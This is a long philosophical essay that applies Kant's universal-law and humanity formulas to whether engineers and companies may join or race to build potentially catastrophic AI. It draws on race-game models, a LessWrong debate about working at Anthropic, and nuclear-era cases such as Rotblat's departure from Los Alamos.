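The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. In the last row, each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

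A rival who wants to universalize its maxim cannot will a law under which it races alone, because the law applies to both sides. That leaves only the first two columns, and in every row it is better if neither races. Even someone who accepts the whole case for racing would therefore prefer a world in which nobody acted on the race maxim.

However, a preference is not a contradiction. A country that gets 2 instead of 3 may just be worse off, as many people are under laws they could still will. A contradiction arises only if racing seriously threatens agency itself, and we can't tell that from the numbers because they combine power, wealth and survival in a single scale.

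Roussel and colleagues separate out the cost of catastrophe in a model of two states, one of which may be ahead of the other. Each state can either race, with a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence if it wins, or pause to make development as safe as possible. They measure the cost of losing control against the benefit of winning safely, and find four kinds of situation:

- In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe would be so costly that both states do best to pause.
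- In "Trust", each does best to pause if it expects the other to pause.
- In "Subversion", the leading state does best to pause and the trailing one to race.
- In "Preemption", both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, and both race.

In their formulas, the best choice depends on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning would be. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build the system. If each thinks losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best to pause if the other does. Above that, each does best to pause even if the other races. On these assumptions, anyone who thinks extinction would be far more than nine times as bad as victory would be good should therefore pause whatever the rival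 does.

The formulas also imply that both states always do better if both pause than if both race, however small the harm from losing control. This follows from Roussel and colleagues' assumptions that when both states pause, each keeps the same chance of winning and the danger disappears. The model also treats delay as harmless, so it does not address the objection that people would die because of the wait.

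The paper has not undergone peer review, and its agreement with *Against racing to AGI* is not independent, since Dung is an author of both. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. The results still help show what each side has to assume.

It seems that a rational agent cannot will the race maxim as a law if she thinks a race seriously endangers everyone and a mutual pause would protect her from both her rivals and the technology. People who act on the race maxim want to be safe from domination, which free and effective agency also requires, and a world where nobody races serves that purpose better. She could will the version of the reciprocal maxim in which everyone stops together, because as a law it allows that world. Neither conclusion settles what she should do if her rival refuses to stop.

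### Is a wide duty too weak?

If the gain maxim leads only to a contradiction in will, acting on it violates only a wide duty. It would be strange if Kant strictly forbade lying to get a loan but left people some discretion about endangering everyone alive.

Korsgaard's objection to treating the ban on killing as a wide duty applies here. Wide duties tell us which ends to have, and the law cannot make anyone have an end. If the mother who kills a crying baby has violated only a wide duty, she lacks a virtue but has not committed an injustice that the state may punish. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant also recognizes some strict duties of virtue, such as the duty not to kill oneself. Korsgaard allows that one might derive these from the contradiction in will test. But the law cannot enforce them either, so a duty of this kind would not be enough for murder, or for a project that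 might kill billions.

Herman answers that a wide duty can still be very serious. She distinguishes people's claims not to have their vulnerability exploited from their claims to have their needs met, and bases both on the conditions of agency. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* raises the question of how to rank these claims, such as whether we should feed the starving before we try to reduce violence. The same difficulty arises with AI, where some people need cures and everyone is vulnerable to a catastrophe. Herman's account makes both urgent but does not rank them.

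The paper's own proposal models the duty not to kill others on Kant's later argument against suicide. Kant treats suicide as a breach of strict duty because it destroys the body on which a person's capacity to reason and act depends. The paper argues that killing other people is wrong for the same reason. Strict duties would then protect the basic conditions of rational agency, while wide duties would help it to flourish. If this is right, a project that threatens everyone's survival is a matter of strict duty. But the proposal relies on more than the universal law tests, and it covers killing people more clearly than taking a 2% risk of killing them.

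Kleingeld replies to Herman that only people with good maxims have any latitude. She bases this on a passage in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:390), where Kant says that latitude permits limiting one maxim of duty by another, but not making exceptions. He compares merit to a positive number, failure to adopt a required end to zero, and principled refusal to serve it to a negative number. Kleingeld points out that even failing to adopt the end is a breach of duty.

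One duty can limit another, so the engineer's duty to support her children might excuse her from spending her evenings campaigning for AI safety. Her interest in the work could not, because it is not a duty. But even her duty to her children limits only how much she does for a good end, and does not make the gain maxim a good one.

This reply removes most of the worry about permissibility, but a wide duty doesn't tell the engineer what to do instead. She might serve the end of protecting people by refusing the job, working on safety or pressing for a treaty. The reply also doesn't answer Korsgaard's point about enforcement, since a government cannot ban a maxim. Korsgaard notes, however, that Kant derives the duties of justice in *The Metaphysics of Morals* from a separate principle, not from the Formula of Universal Law. This principle requires each person's outward actions to be consistent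 with everyone's freedom under universal law. A government that wanted to stop a project because it might kill everyone could appeal to that principle without finding out why anybody had joined.

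## Does a failed test condemn the work or only the excuse?

The universal law tests, unlike Kant's principle of right, depend on why a person joined a project. So the engineer can concede that the gain maxim fails and still ask why she should give up the job. Perhaps she only needs a better reason for doing it.

Kleingeld holds that the Formula of Universal Law concerns the permissibility of actions only indirectly. Kant gives her some support in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:388), which she cites. He writes there that ethics gives laws only for the maxims of actions, while right gives laws for the actions themselves. Korsgaard's account has a similar result. If the tests check whether a reason is sufficient for an action, a failure shows that this reason was insufficient, and someone else may have a better one.

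But Kant does not always separate maxims from actions so sharply. When he explains the two kinds of contradiction, he speaks of actions whose maxims nobody can conceive or will as universal laws. He also clearly thinks that the lying promise is wrong, however a cleverer borrower might justify it. So there must be some way to get from a failed maxim to a forbidden act.

### Two engineers on the same team

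Suppose the engineer and a colleague do the same job, writing software that lets their company train larger AI models faster. The engineer acts on the gain maxim, while her colleague, who believes the next applicant would have cut corners, acts on the safer-hands maxim. On most days, nobody could tell from their work who was acting on which maxim.

If the danger is serious, the engineer's maxim fails the contradiction in will test. This shows that an attractive job and an available replacement do not entitle her, or anyone else, to join. It also shows that she is willing to see other people endangered for things she could mostly get elsewhere. It does not show that her work is bad. She may be a more careful programmer than her replacement, and the team might be worse without her.

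Her colleague's maxim passes in most circumstances, but this does not show that the job is acceptable. The maxim applies only when the job would otherwise go to someone less careful. If the next applicant would have been just as careful, the colleague has acted in good faith on a permissible maxim in a situation it does not cover. Her mistake concerns somebody she has probably never met, so we might not blame her much, but her justification for taking the job still rests on a false belief.

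The two maxims lead to different conduct once circumstances change. Suppose a manager asks both women to skip a safety check so that the company can release a model before a rival does. If the engineer applies the same reasoning, she will skip it, since somebody else would if she refused. Her colleague joined to prevent this sort of thing, and would give up her maxim by going along with it. So other people have a practical reason to care why the engineer joined, even while her work is faultless.

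Kleingeld points out that we can apply Kant's test to the maxims we attribute to others when we praise or blame them. We then have to attribute the right maxim, which is hard to infer from the work alone because people can do the same work on different maxims.

### Parfit's egoist

Parfit thought that judging acts by their maxims condemned far too much. In *On What Matters* (2011), he takes Kant's formula to mean that people act wrongly whenever they could not will their maxim as a universal law. He then imagines an egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever would be best for himself. The egoist could not rationally will that everyone act on this maxim, because he would lose help he might need. But he acts on it when he puts on a warm coat, pays his debts to protect his reputation, or saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. The formula seems to imply that all these acts are wrong,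 which is absurd.

Parfit's objection would also apply to the engineer if she did something harmless or useful to advance her career, such as fixing a security hole to impress her manager.

One Kantian reply is that Parfit has confused doing a wrong act with acting on a wrong maxim. Kant himself distinguishes an act that merely conforms to duty from one done out of duty. His example in the *Groundwork* is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else, because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper deserves no moral credit, but he does not wrong his customers. In the same way, the egoist ought to change his maxim but need not take off his coat. This reply seems right, but if we accept it, we can no longer use the formula alone to tell which acts are wrong, and many people turn to Kant's tests to find that out.

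Another reply is that Parfit describes the maxim too broadly, because the egoist puts on his coat to keep warm, and everyone can will that people do that. But a narrower description would also help the engineer, who could say that she is taking a well-paid job to support herself, which sounds just as innocent.

The two cases differ, though, because the egoist's indifference to other people plays no part in his putting on a coat, and a kind man would have put one on too. The engineer thinks her project could cause a catastrophe, so she needs a way to set that danger aside before she can accept, and she uses the claim that someone else would do the work. A maxim that omits both the danger and the excuse omits the part of her reasoning that needs testing. So it seems fair to test her on the gain maxim but not to fault the egoist for putting on his coat.

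Parfit's remedy was to stop using maxims in this way and instead test what a person is doing, described in morally relevant terms. The two engineers would then get the same verdict, since they do the same work. Kantians who want to keep maxims need another way to judge the act itself.

### Could anyone do the job on a good maxim?

A Kantian can say that an act is wrong if no permissible maxim could support it. On this view, an egoist does nothing wrong by wearing a coat or rescuing a child, because plenty of permissible maxims support those acts. The view also explains why a lying promise is itself wrong, and not just the borrower's reason for making it, provided Kant is right that no maxim of lying to get a loan would pass the test.

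The proposal needs limits, because people can invent a maxim for anything. Someone who has never heard that AI might be dangerous could take the engineer's job on an ordinary maxim about earning a living, and that maxim would pass. If his ignorance were enough to make the job permissible for her, nobody could do wrong by joining a project. So we should ask whether someone who knew what the engineer knows, including the danger, could take the job on a permissible maxim that the engineer might really act on.

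Whether a failed test condemns the work depends on the project. Suppose first that the system would be harmful in anyone's hands and that the company could not build it without careful people. Then the gain maxim fails, and so does the safer-hands maxim, at least on the practical reading. Unless some other maxim supports the job, it is wrong for both women, however kind the colleague's motives are.

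Suppose that reckless people will finish the system anyway and that a careful engineer would make it less dangerous. The safer-hands maxim then supports taking the job. If the engineer happens to be careful, the work is permissible, but not for the reason she gives. She is like the egoist who rescues the child for a reward.

Finally, suppose that any replacement would be just as careful as the engineer. The safer-hands maxim no longer applies, and anyone defending the job needs another purpose for it. The obvious candidate is the enthusiast's purpose, which is to bring about cures and other benefits that she thinks are worth the risk. Her maxim might pass, but only if a rational agent could will that people build dangerous technology on those terms. We would then have to ask whether the project is worth doing at all, which the engineer's excuse had seemed to let her avoid.

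### Judging conduct whatever the motive

Kant's principle of right (6:230) lets us judge the work without asking about maxims of this sort, because it concerns only whether outward conduct is consistent with everyone's freedom. Nobody can require me to adopt this principle as my own maxim (6:231). I may be indifferent to your freedom, or even wish that I could interfere with it, as long as I do not interfere with it in my outward conduct. By this standard, either both engineers act rightly or both act wrongly.

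It is harder to say which they do. Neither woman endangers anyone just by writing software. The danger arises when the company trains and deploys a model, so the principle applies more readily to the company than to its staff. Employees may share responsibility for what they help a company do, as a getaway driver shares responsibility for a robbery. A court would not excuse the driver because the gang had another driver ready. But people agree that robbery is wrong, and they disagree about whether it is wrong to train a model that might cause a catastrophe.

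Kant's idea of freedom helps a little here. He describes it as independence from being constrained by another person's choice (6:237), so a person can lose some of it before anyone harms her. If a company may decide on its own whether to expose everyone to a 2% risk of death, everyone's life depends on what the company chooses. That is true even if the company is scrupulous and nothing goes wrong, so an objection on this ground applies to careful builders as much as to reckless ones.

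Motorists endanger strangers too, but under public rules that bind every driver and that citizens can change. A Kantian could therefore accept cars and still object to a private decision to run a much larger risk, without having to say how many percentage points are too many. This seems a better answer to the threshold problem than any particular figure. It also makes the case against the company depend partly on the law. The same project might be wrong if a company starts it on its own authority but permissible if a legitimate public body, answerable to the people at risk, approves it under strict conditions.

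### Could the people at risk agree?

Kant also states his supreme principle as the Formula of Humanity, which requires us always to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means (4:429). He applies this to the lying promise, writing that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him". The lender wants his money back, and the borrower's plan works only because the lender does not know about it.

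Unlike the lender, the strangers whom an AI project endangers are not being used. The engineer's work would go just as well if they did not exist, so the ban on treating people merely as means does not fit her case neatly. The requirement to treat people as ends fits better because it covers those we harm or neglect without using them. Kant's remark about agreement also suggests asking whether the strangers could agree to the risk.

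Philosophers understand "could agree" in at least two ways. In "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), O'Neill argues that people must have a genuine chance to consent or refuse, and that deception and coercion are wrong because they take that chance away. Parfit focuses on people's reasons, proposing that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent if they knew the facts and had the power to decide.

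O'Neill's formulation makes nearly any global risk hard to justify. A villager far from the laboratory has no chance to refuse a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a company cannot get consent from eight billion people. But if everyone had a veto, nobody could build a dam or run an airline either. The natural remedy is for people to consent or refuse through their governments, which leads back to public rules.

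On Parfit's version, as in the contradiction in will test, much depends on what the risk is for. People could hardly have good reason to accept a large risk for the sake of the engineers' careers, but they might accept a careful builder if a reckless one would otherwise build the same thing. They would then be agreeing to the project and its effects, not to the motives of the people who work on it, just as we buy bread from bakers who only want our money.

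Parfit describes a gangster who regards the man who sells him coffee as no more than a vending machine. He would rob the man if it were worth the trouble, but he pays for his coffee. His attitude is appalling, but there is nothing wrong with his buying the coffee. Similarly, the engineer may care nothing for the people she endangers and still do work they could agree to, while her colleague may care about them a great deal and do work they could not agree to.

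### The argument over Anthropic

People have argued about this in public without mentioning Kant. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, urged people in 2025 not to do research at Anthropic that makes its models more powerful (*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong). He wrote that dozens of people did such research there because they thought it was good on balance to have Anthropic at the frontier, although they would have refused to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he described them correctly, they were acting on the safer-hands maxim.

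Samin thought they were mistaken about the facts. He believed Anthropic's participation in the race made it more likely that everyone would die, and would make them die sooner.

A critic answered with an example. Suppose someone at Anthropic believes the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. It is then not obvious that she should stop, particularly if being at the frontier helps Anthropic do safety research, influence laws or set practices that competitors copy.

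Another commenter pointed out that the comparison leaves out the possibility that both companies build. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%, so the total risk is about 40%, compared with 30% from the other company alone. To keep the total at 30%, Anthropic's presence would have to cut the other company's risk to about 18%. The critic thought such influence was possible, but nobody in the exchange had evidence of its size.

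Other participants would have objected even if the figures were favourable. One saw no principle that would let Anthropic build the technology but forbid everyone else to. He said that if someone were killing him and his friends because she thought somebody worse would otherwise do it, he would still ask her to stop. He also denied that you may murder a man because several other people plan to, even if you act first and use a method that is slightly more likely to fail.

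The critic replied that murder was the wrong comparison. If you do not murder someone, they normally live, whereas if one company stops building AGI, another may build it and everyone may die anyway. The critic compared this to surgery, where a surgeon is allowed to perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The response was that a surgeon may not do this without the patient's consent.

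The critic is right that the danger may remain if the better-intentioned builder stops, and that this matters to the people at risk, since someone who faces a 30% chance of death has reason to want it to be 20%. But the surgeon example shows that lowering a person's risk does not by itself give others authority to choose a new risk for her. We make an exception for an unconscious patient because nobody can ask her and a delay would kill her. The public can be asked, and companies can tell people what they believe about the danger and support laws that would let governments refuse on the public's behalf.

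Another participant suggested something similar, that if a builder explains loudly in public what it is doing and asks society to shut down the whole industry, society's failure to do so is analogous to consent. This is too generous, since people fail to stop things for many reasons, including that they have not heard the warning or do not believe it. But it is better to ask and get no answer than not to ask. Explaining and asking in this way is also a reasonable standard for a company that acts on the safer-hands maxim. One commenter said that if people at Anthropic really thought the odds were as the critic described, they should say so and urge the American government to stop everyone, Anthropic included. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, which partly meets that standard.

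One commenter thought that if the public understood that a company was creating minds far cleverer than any person, with a double-digit chance of killing everyone, there would be riots around the world. He doubted that people would be calmer on hearing that the company's own contribution to the risk was small, because they would care about the threat to their lives. A sceptic asked whether the same reasoning predicted riots against the inventors of nuclear weapons. People's reactions are in any case a poor guide to what they could reasonably accept, since they may reject a good bargain out of fear or put up with a bad one because they are comfortable.

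It is also uncertain how much danger would remain if a builder stopped. One critic thought the other companies would carry on much as before. Someone else replied that almost nobody has shut down a multibillion-dollar business for fear of causing human extinction, and that doing so would alarm the public and the staff of every other company. A third participant guessed that AGI would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. These are all guesses, and the last was made before the rapid progress of 2026.

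### Would she give up her place?

The safer-hands maxim is the most flattering of the four, so people who give it as their reason have a motive to exaggerate. One way to check is to ask whether they would leave if someone more careful could take their place.

Asking whether the colleague would leave if a more careful person could replace her is a better check than asking the same about someone equally careful. With an equally careful replacement, the outcome is the same whether she stays or goes, so she might stay for some incidental reason without having misled anyone about why she joined. With a more careful one, staying makes the outcome worse. She was supposed to be there to make it less bad, so if she stays anyway, she has another purpose.

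The question is about a single place that one of two people will fill, when the colleague could live comfortably without it. If the company could hire both people, she would have no reason to make room. She might also do harm elsewhere if she left, or be unable to pay her rent. Her reluctance in any of these cases would not show that she was insincere.

Even then she may answer wrongly without lying. Kant thought that even the most searching self-examination never fully uncovers our secret motives (4:407). And most people who worry about safety probably consider themselves more careful than whoever would replace them, so they can easily promise to leave when someone more careful comes along. The colleague's promise means more if she can say beforehand what would count as more careful, or if she has helped the company look for such people.

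Her choice of employer is some evidence that she cares who builds the technology. According to Samin, the Anthropic staff he was criticizing would not do the same work for its competitors. Her choice is weak evidence if Anthropic also pays well and has pleasant offices. Giving something up, as Coxon did when he left before his options vested, is better evidence.

An engineer might work on dangerous projects for the pay, but only when leaving would not make them any safer. Even if she would sincerely give up her place to someone more careful, that does not settle whether she should be there. If a hundred equally careful people adopt her policy, none of them ever has to leave, and together they can staff a project that nobody would otherwise have built. Her restriction improves on the gain maxim but does not remove the danger that arises when everyone adopts that maxim.

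### Capability research, safety research and outside evaluation

Both engineers so far do capability research, which is the hardest work to justify with the safer-hands maxim. The job is to make models more powerful, and a careful person who does it well makes them more powerful sooner. Her care can still matter if she decides what to train, notices a hazard others would miss, or can stop a training run. A junior engineer who tunes software has fewer such opportunities, so her claim to be making the outcome less bad is weaker.

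One of Samin's critics defended capability work at the level of the company, arguing that if Anthropic had never existed, investors would have paid other companies to do the same research. Anthropic was just the middleman, he said, and "You cannot stem the flow, you can only decide how much goes through you." On this view, the company's achievement was to divert some of the money to safety. This is the same excuse, and it may be roughly true of money, but it is less convincing about exceptional researchers. Someone in the same discussion observed that important breakthroughs often come from small groups working on ideas that are unpopular until they succeed. Such a researcher may have unusual influence over safety, but she cannot also say that the project would move just as fast without her.

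Samin made an exception for safety research, telling people to work on alignment at Anthropic if they must. A permissible maxim for such work is easy to find, because anyone can will that people try to make dangerous technology safer. The people at risk could also readily agree to it. If the engineer moved to a safety team only for the salary, she would again be like the egoist who saves the child, doing something good on a maxim that does her no credit.

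It is unclear whether safety research makes AI safer. One participant in the Samin thread thought that most people doing alignment research had no convincing plan for keeping their discoveries from helping capability research. The opposing argument was that if the world spends about $200 billion a year on capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety, a company that adds $10 billion to the first and $0.9 billion to the second increases capability spending by 5% and safety spending tenfold. The figures were one commenter's rough estimates, and money may buy progress more easily in one field than in the other. A safety team's success can also give its company the confidence to release a system earlier.

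The question about giving up one's place suits safety research less well, since a second good safety researcher is usually welcome. A more revealing question is what a safety researcher would do if her findings gave the company a reason to delay a profitable model. If she would keep quiet to protect her position, her maxim is closer to the gain maxim.

An outside evaluator such as METR tests models without building them, so it has less need of the excuse. If somebody else would test a model just as well, the evaluator does no harm by either testing it or declining. Her maxim can still affect what she writes, since wanting the company's next contract may tempt her to soften a bad result. The safer-hands maxim is most convincing here, because if every evaluator refused to leave the work to someone more lenient, a company looking for an easy examiner would not find one.

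The position changes if a company cannot release a model without an evaluator's approval, because the law requires it or customers insist. The project then cannot go ahead without evaluators, and one who approves a model because another firm would have approved it is relying on the excuse as much as any engineer. Unlike the engineer, she can also publish her findings on how large the danger is, which the people at risk need to know before they can agree to it or refuse it.

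## When others really will go ahead

The careful engineer's case for joining was strongest when reckless people would finish the system whether she joined or not. Suppose ten enthusiasts are working on it, need nobody else, and cannot be talked out of it. If the engineer stays away, the danger is just as great. If she runs a careful company and closes it, the danger may even grow, because only the enthusiasts will be left building the system. Her excuse is now independently true. Philosophers call this partial compliance, meaning that some people do not follow the principle that everyone ought to follow.

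Kant imagined a kingdom of ends, a community whose members make its laws together and treat one another as ends, and he thought it would exist if everyone followed the right maxims. But he admits in the *Groundwork* (4:438–439) that someone who follows them strictly cannot count on other people to do so, or on nature to make him happy in return. Kant says the law that he should act as a lawmaking member of this merely possible kingdom still "remains in its full force" because it commands categorically.

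A categorical command applies regardless of what result the agent wants. Kant thinks the engineer's duty comes from her own reason, so other people cannot cancel it by behaving badly. If it came instead from the good that general compliance would do, it would lapse once enough people stopped complying.

As Doyle (2010) explains in *Kantian nonideal theory and nuclear proliferation*, some followers of Thomas Hobbes hold that moral obligations bind states only if the states can reasonably expect each other to honour agreements. Nobody enforces promises between states, so on this view a state whose existence is under threat may do what it must to survive. An AI company could make the same argument about an industry without binding safety rules.

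Kant's answer is easier to accept if we recognize that other people's failures can change what a duty requires without removing the duty. Suppose two sailors agree to share a night watch and one of them falls asleep. The other does not gain a right to sleep too, but she may now have to stay on deck through his half of the night. The engineer, however, wants other people's conduct to release her from her duty.

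### Acting as if everyone complied

The passage in the *Groundwork* does not settle how long the second sailor should stay awake. Parfit thought that Kant's test often gives the wrong answer for people in her position. In *On What Matters* he objects that it has us act as if we lived in an ideal world where everyone follows the same principle, even when doing so in the actual world would be disastrous. If everyone were a pacifist, nobody would need to resist an aggressor, but a country that gives up its weapons while its neighbours keep theirs may be conquered.

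The race maxim is open to this objection because it failed the contradiction-in-will test mainly by comparison with a much safer world where nobody races. That world is unavailable when a rival will certainly race, so the company can only choose between racing too and letting the rival race alone.

Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, traces the trouble to a confusion about the word "universal". If a reason justifies an action for me, it must justify the same action for anyone in the same circumstances, wherever they are and whatever the people around them are doing. Philosophers call this kind of requirement supervenience. Forschler thinks Kant was looking for this but instead asked whether I could will that everyone in one world follow my maxim at once. That question adds a circumstance that was not in the maxim, namely that everyone else is following it too.

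Some bad maxims pass Kant's test because of that added circumstance. Forschler gives three examples:

- To arrive safely, I will always drive on the left.
- To promote peace, I will never use violence against another human being.
- When several people could help someone in need, I will work out my share of the help and give exactly that much.

Everyone could follow any of these maxims without trouble. But a person who drives on the left in France will probably kill somebody. The third maxim fails less visibly. If ten people could save a stranger by raising £1,000 for an operation, each person's share is £100. If only three of them pay, they raise £300 and the stranger doesn't get the operation.

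Kantians have told Forschler that no sane person would adopt the driving maxim, since sane people follow the local convention. He agrees, and says this shows that our common-sense standard is stricter than Kant's test. He also points out that people seriously propose maxims like the other two as answers to war, poverty and climate change.

The maxim "To keep people safe, I will never help to build a dangerous technology" looks much like the pacifist's. Everyone could follow it, and people would then be safe from the technology. If only careful people follow it, the reckless ones will build the technology anyway. Whether this is a disaster depends on who refuses. An engineer who turns down a job leaves the danger roughly unchanged, unlike a driver on the wrong side of the road, who causes the collision himself. At worst her refusal is useless. But a leading company that stops may make things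 worse if it had been keeping its competitors more careful than they would otherwise be.

Forschler's argument does not rescue the gain maxim. He thinks a maxim that fails Kant's test must also fail the stricter one, because a reason that justifies an action in every possible situation would also justify it when everyone acts that way. In his view, the only mistake is treating passing Kant's test as sufficient.

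He would replace Kant's test with one that covers every level of compliance. Parfit considers a similar revision, which asks whether we could will that a maxim be followed by everyone, or by any other number of people, rather than by no one. The maxim of always driving on the left fails this test because we could not will that only one driver in ten follow it, while the maxim of following the local convention passes.

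Forschler's version also counts harms that are merely probable. He imagines someone who rolls six dice every morning and, if they all come up six, kills one person if he expects some advantage from it. The chance is 1 in 46,656, so an individual would hardly ever do it. If all eight billion people had the maxim, about 170,000 would roll six sixes each day. Most people could still achieve most of their ends in that world, so the maxim passes if a contradiction requires that one's ends be impossible to achieve. Forschler thinks a person acts irrationally to the degree that she wills her ends to become less likely to succeed. On this view, the engineer's critics would not have to find the exact level of risk that contradicts the will. Every added risk would count against her maxim, and the project's benefits would count in its favour.

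The drawback is that the repaired test relies on forecasts again. To apply it, the engineer has to estimate what would happen if a tenth, half or nearly all of her colleagues refused, whereas Kant had hoped to judge her maxim without knowing any of that. Forschler accepts that his test may turn Kantian ethics into a kind of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their results. Many Kantians would find that unacceptable.

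### Maxims with an escape clause

A Kantian might prefer to keep the original test and write the behaviour of others into the maxim, since maxims include circumstances. The engineer's company would then pause when its rivals do and build when they do not. Parfit's second objection is that maxims of this kind pass the test too easily. He considers roughly this rule: never use violence unless other people have used aggressive violence, then kill as many people as possible. If everyone followed it, nobody would be the first to attack, so nobody would kill anyone. A rational person could will that world. But in the actual world there are always a few aggressors, so anyone who followed the rule would become a mass murderer.

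A company might adopt a similar rule about AI, under which it will pause if all its rivals pause and otherwise build as fast as it can without any safeguards. This version does not clearly pass, because Parfit's rule starts from peace, whereas AI companies are already racing. If they all adopted this rule today and each waited to see the others pause, they would all drop their safeguards, and a rational agent could hardly will that.

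The company can repair its rule by adding dates. It will pause on 1 January, and if any rival is still training models on 2 January, it will build without safeguards. If everybody follows this rule, everybody pauses on 1 January and the second half never applies. The rule therefore passes, but if a single rival refuses to adopt it, every company that did adopt it is free to build without safeguards.

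The reciprocal maxim has a second half, "continue if they do not". Showing that everyone could will a world in which all developers stop together justifies only the first half, because nobody acts on the second half in that world. Continuing to build when rivals do needs a separate justification. OpenAI seems to recognize something like this in its framework, which limits how far the company may loosen its rules to match a competitor.

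### The murderer at the door

Kantians have long known about this difficulty. Korsgaard admits that Kant's theory is "least helpful and least plausible" when other people have already introduced evil into the situation. She mentions his claim that there is never a right to revolution, and his argument against the French writer Benjamin Constant that you may not lie to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether his victim is inside. She thinks the theory works best against the temptation to make an exception of oneself, which is the kind of evil that most people meet every day.

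She returned to the murderer in "The Right to Lie" (1986), where she argues that Kant's two formulas give different answers. The Formula of Universal Law permits lying to him. The murderer has not told you what he is planning and assumes you have not guessed, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. The Formula of Humanity forbids the lie, because you cannot deceive someone with his agreement.

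Korsgaard applies the formulas at two levels. The Formula of Humanity describes how people should treat one another when they can rely on each other's decency, and it remains a goal to work towards when they can't. The Formula of Universal Law is a minimum that applies in all conditions. So you may lie to the murderer, but you may not treat his wickedness as permission to do anything you please.

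This would answer both of Parfit's objections, at least in outline. People would no longer have to act as if the kingdom of ends already existed. And a company could not defend the rule about 2 January by showing that it passes the universal law test, because a company that abandons its safeguards when a rival cheats is not working towards a world where the people at risk could agree to what it does.

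The lie to the murderer differs from the AI case in a way that seems important. The lie deceives the person who created the problem, while a careful company that builds a dangerous system because its rival is building one endangers everyone, including people who have never wronged anyone. The rival's recklessness may be a good reason to treat the rival differently, but it takes more argument to show that it is a reason to put the rest of the world at risk.

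The philosopher Tamar Schapiro explains differently why the usual rules can stop applying. Her paper "Compliance, Complicity, and the Nature of Nonideal Conditions" (2003) starts from the worry that someone who keeps to the rules among wrongdoers may become their accomplice. She argues, roughly, that what an action amounts to depends partly on what the people around you are doing. An honest answer normally contributes to a practice that both speakers share, but the murderer is only exploiting that practice, so an honest answer to him contributes instead to his crime.

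This does little to help the engineer. Telling the murderer the truth gives him what he needs, whereas an engineer who refuses a job gives the reckless builders nothing. She would contribute through her work, so refusing it keeps her from being an accomplice. A company's position is less clear, because if it shuts down, its staff and computing power may well go to the rival it was trying to hold back.

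### Kantians and the bomb

Kantians have argued about partial compliance most in connection with nuclear weapons. According to Doyle, nearly all of them condemned nuclear deterrence in the 1980s. One argument was that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, and a state that deters its enemies has to train people to carry out a massacre if deterrence fails. Some concluded that states should disarm unilaterally and unconditionally.

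Doyle thinks that these writers applied Kant's account of an ideal world to a problem in which nobody can assume that others will comply. He finds the beginnings of a theory for such conditions in other works by Kant, including *Perpetual Peace*. The theory's principles would aim to reduce insecurity and injustice without requiring a state to correct every injustice at once. He argues that, under strict conditions, it is morally permissible for a state such as Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it.

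His main example is the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. Iraq used chemical weapons, Iran complained to the UN Security Council, and the Council kept silent. In 1988 the Iranian politician Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani remarked that the world's moral teachings had little effect once a war became serious, and that Iran should equip itself with such weapons. Rafsanjani could say that he had tried the lawful remedy and it had failed.

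An AI company that cites its rivals' behaviour has usually suffered no attack and may not have asked any authority for protection. Doyle's argument suggests that it should at least have tried to get binding rules before claiming that necessity leaves it no choice. He also denies that necessity stands outside morality. Leaders who say that a threat to the nation justifies anything are relying on the moral view that people owe more to their fellow citizens than to foreigners and that the nation must survive at all costs. Someone who says that her country has to win the AI race is relying on a similar view, which other people may reject.

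The permission may be reasonable for any one state but still leave them all in more danger once several have used it. Doyle reports fears that if Iran obtained the bomb, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and perhaps Turkey would want one too. Each would have grounds much like Iran's. The careful engineers found the same problem when each joined to keep out someone worse.

One of Kant's rules for states at war addresses this. Doyle cites the article in *Perpetual Peace* (8:346) that forbids hostile acts that would make lasting peace impossible by leaving the two sides unable to trust each other again. Kant is giving instructions here for a world in which people are already doing wrong. He wants the states to keep peace possible, though he does not ask them to behave as if they were already at peace.

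### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had worked with Chadwick in Liverpool, tried to live by a maxim that depended on what others did. He explained his choices in "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985). He thought Germany might build an atomic bomb, and that only an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using it. This is the race maxim with safety as its purpose, much as Frisch and Peierls had stated it.

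In 1944, at Los Alamos, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked. When it became clear near the end of the year that Germany would not have a bomb, he asked to leave, and he was gone before the new year.

Many of his colleagues had joined out of the same fear, and almost all of them stayed. When he asked why, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, or worried about their careers. Some of these were new reasons that deserved consideration on their own merits. But the scientists who stayed out of curiosity had changed from the race maxim to the gain maxim, perhaps without noticing, since their daily work had not changed.

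Rotblat satisfies Korsgaard's second level fairly well. He departed from an ideal because of a particular threat and returned to it when the threat ended. He then moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West met to discuss arms control. The meetings contributed to the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organization in 1995.

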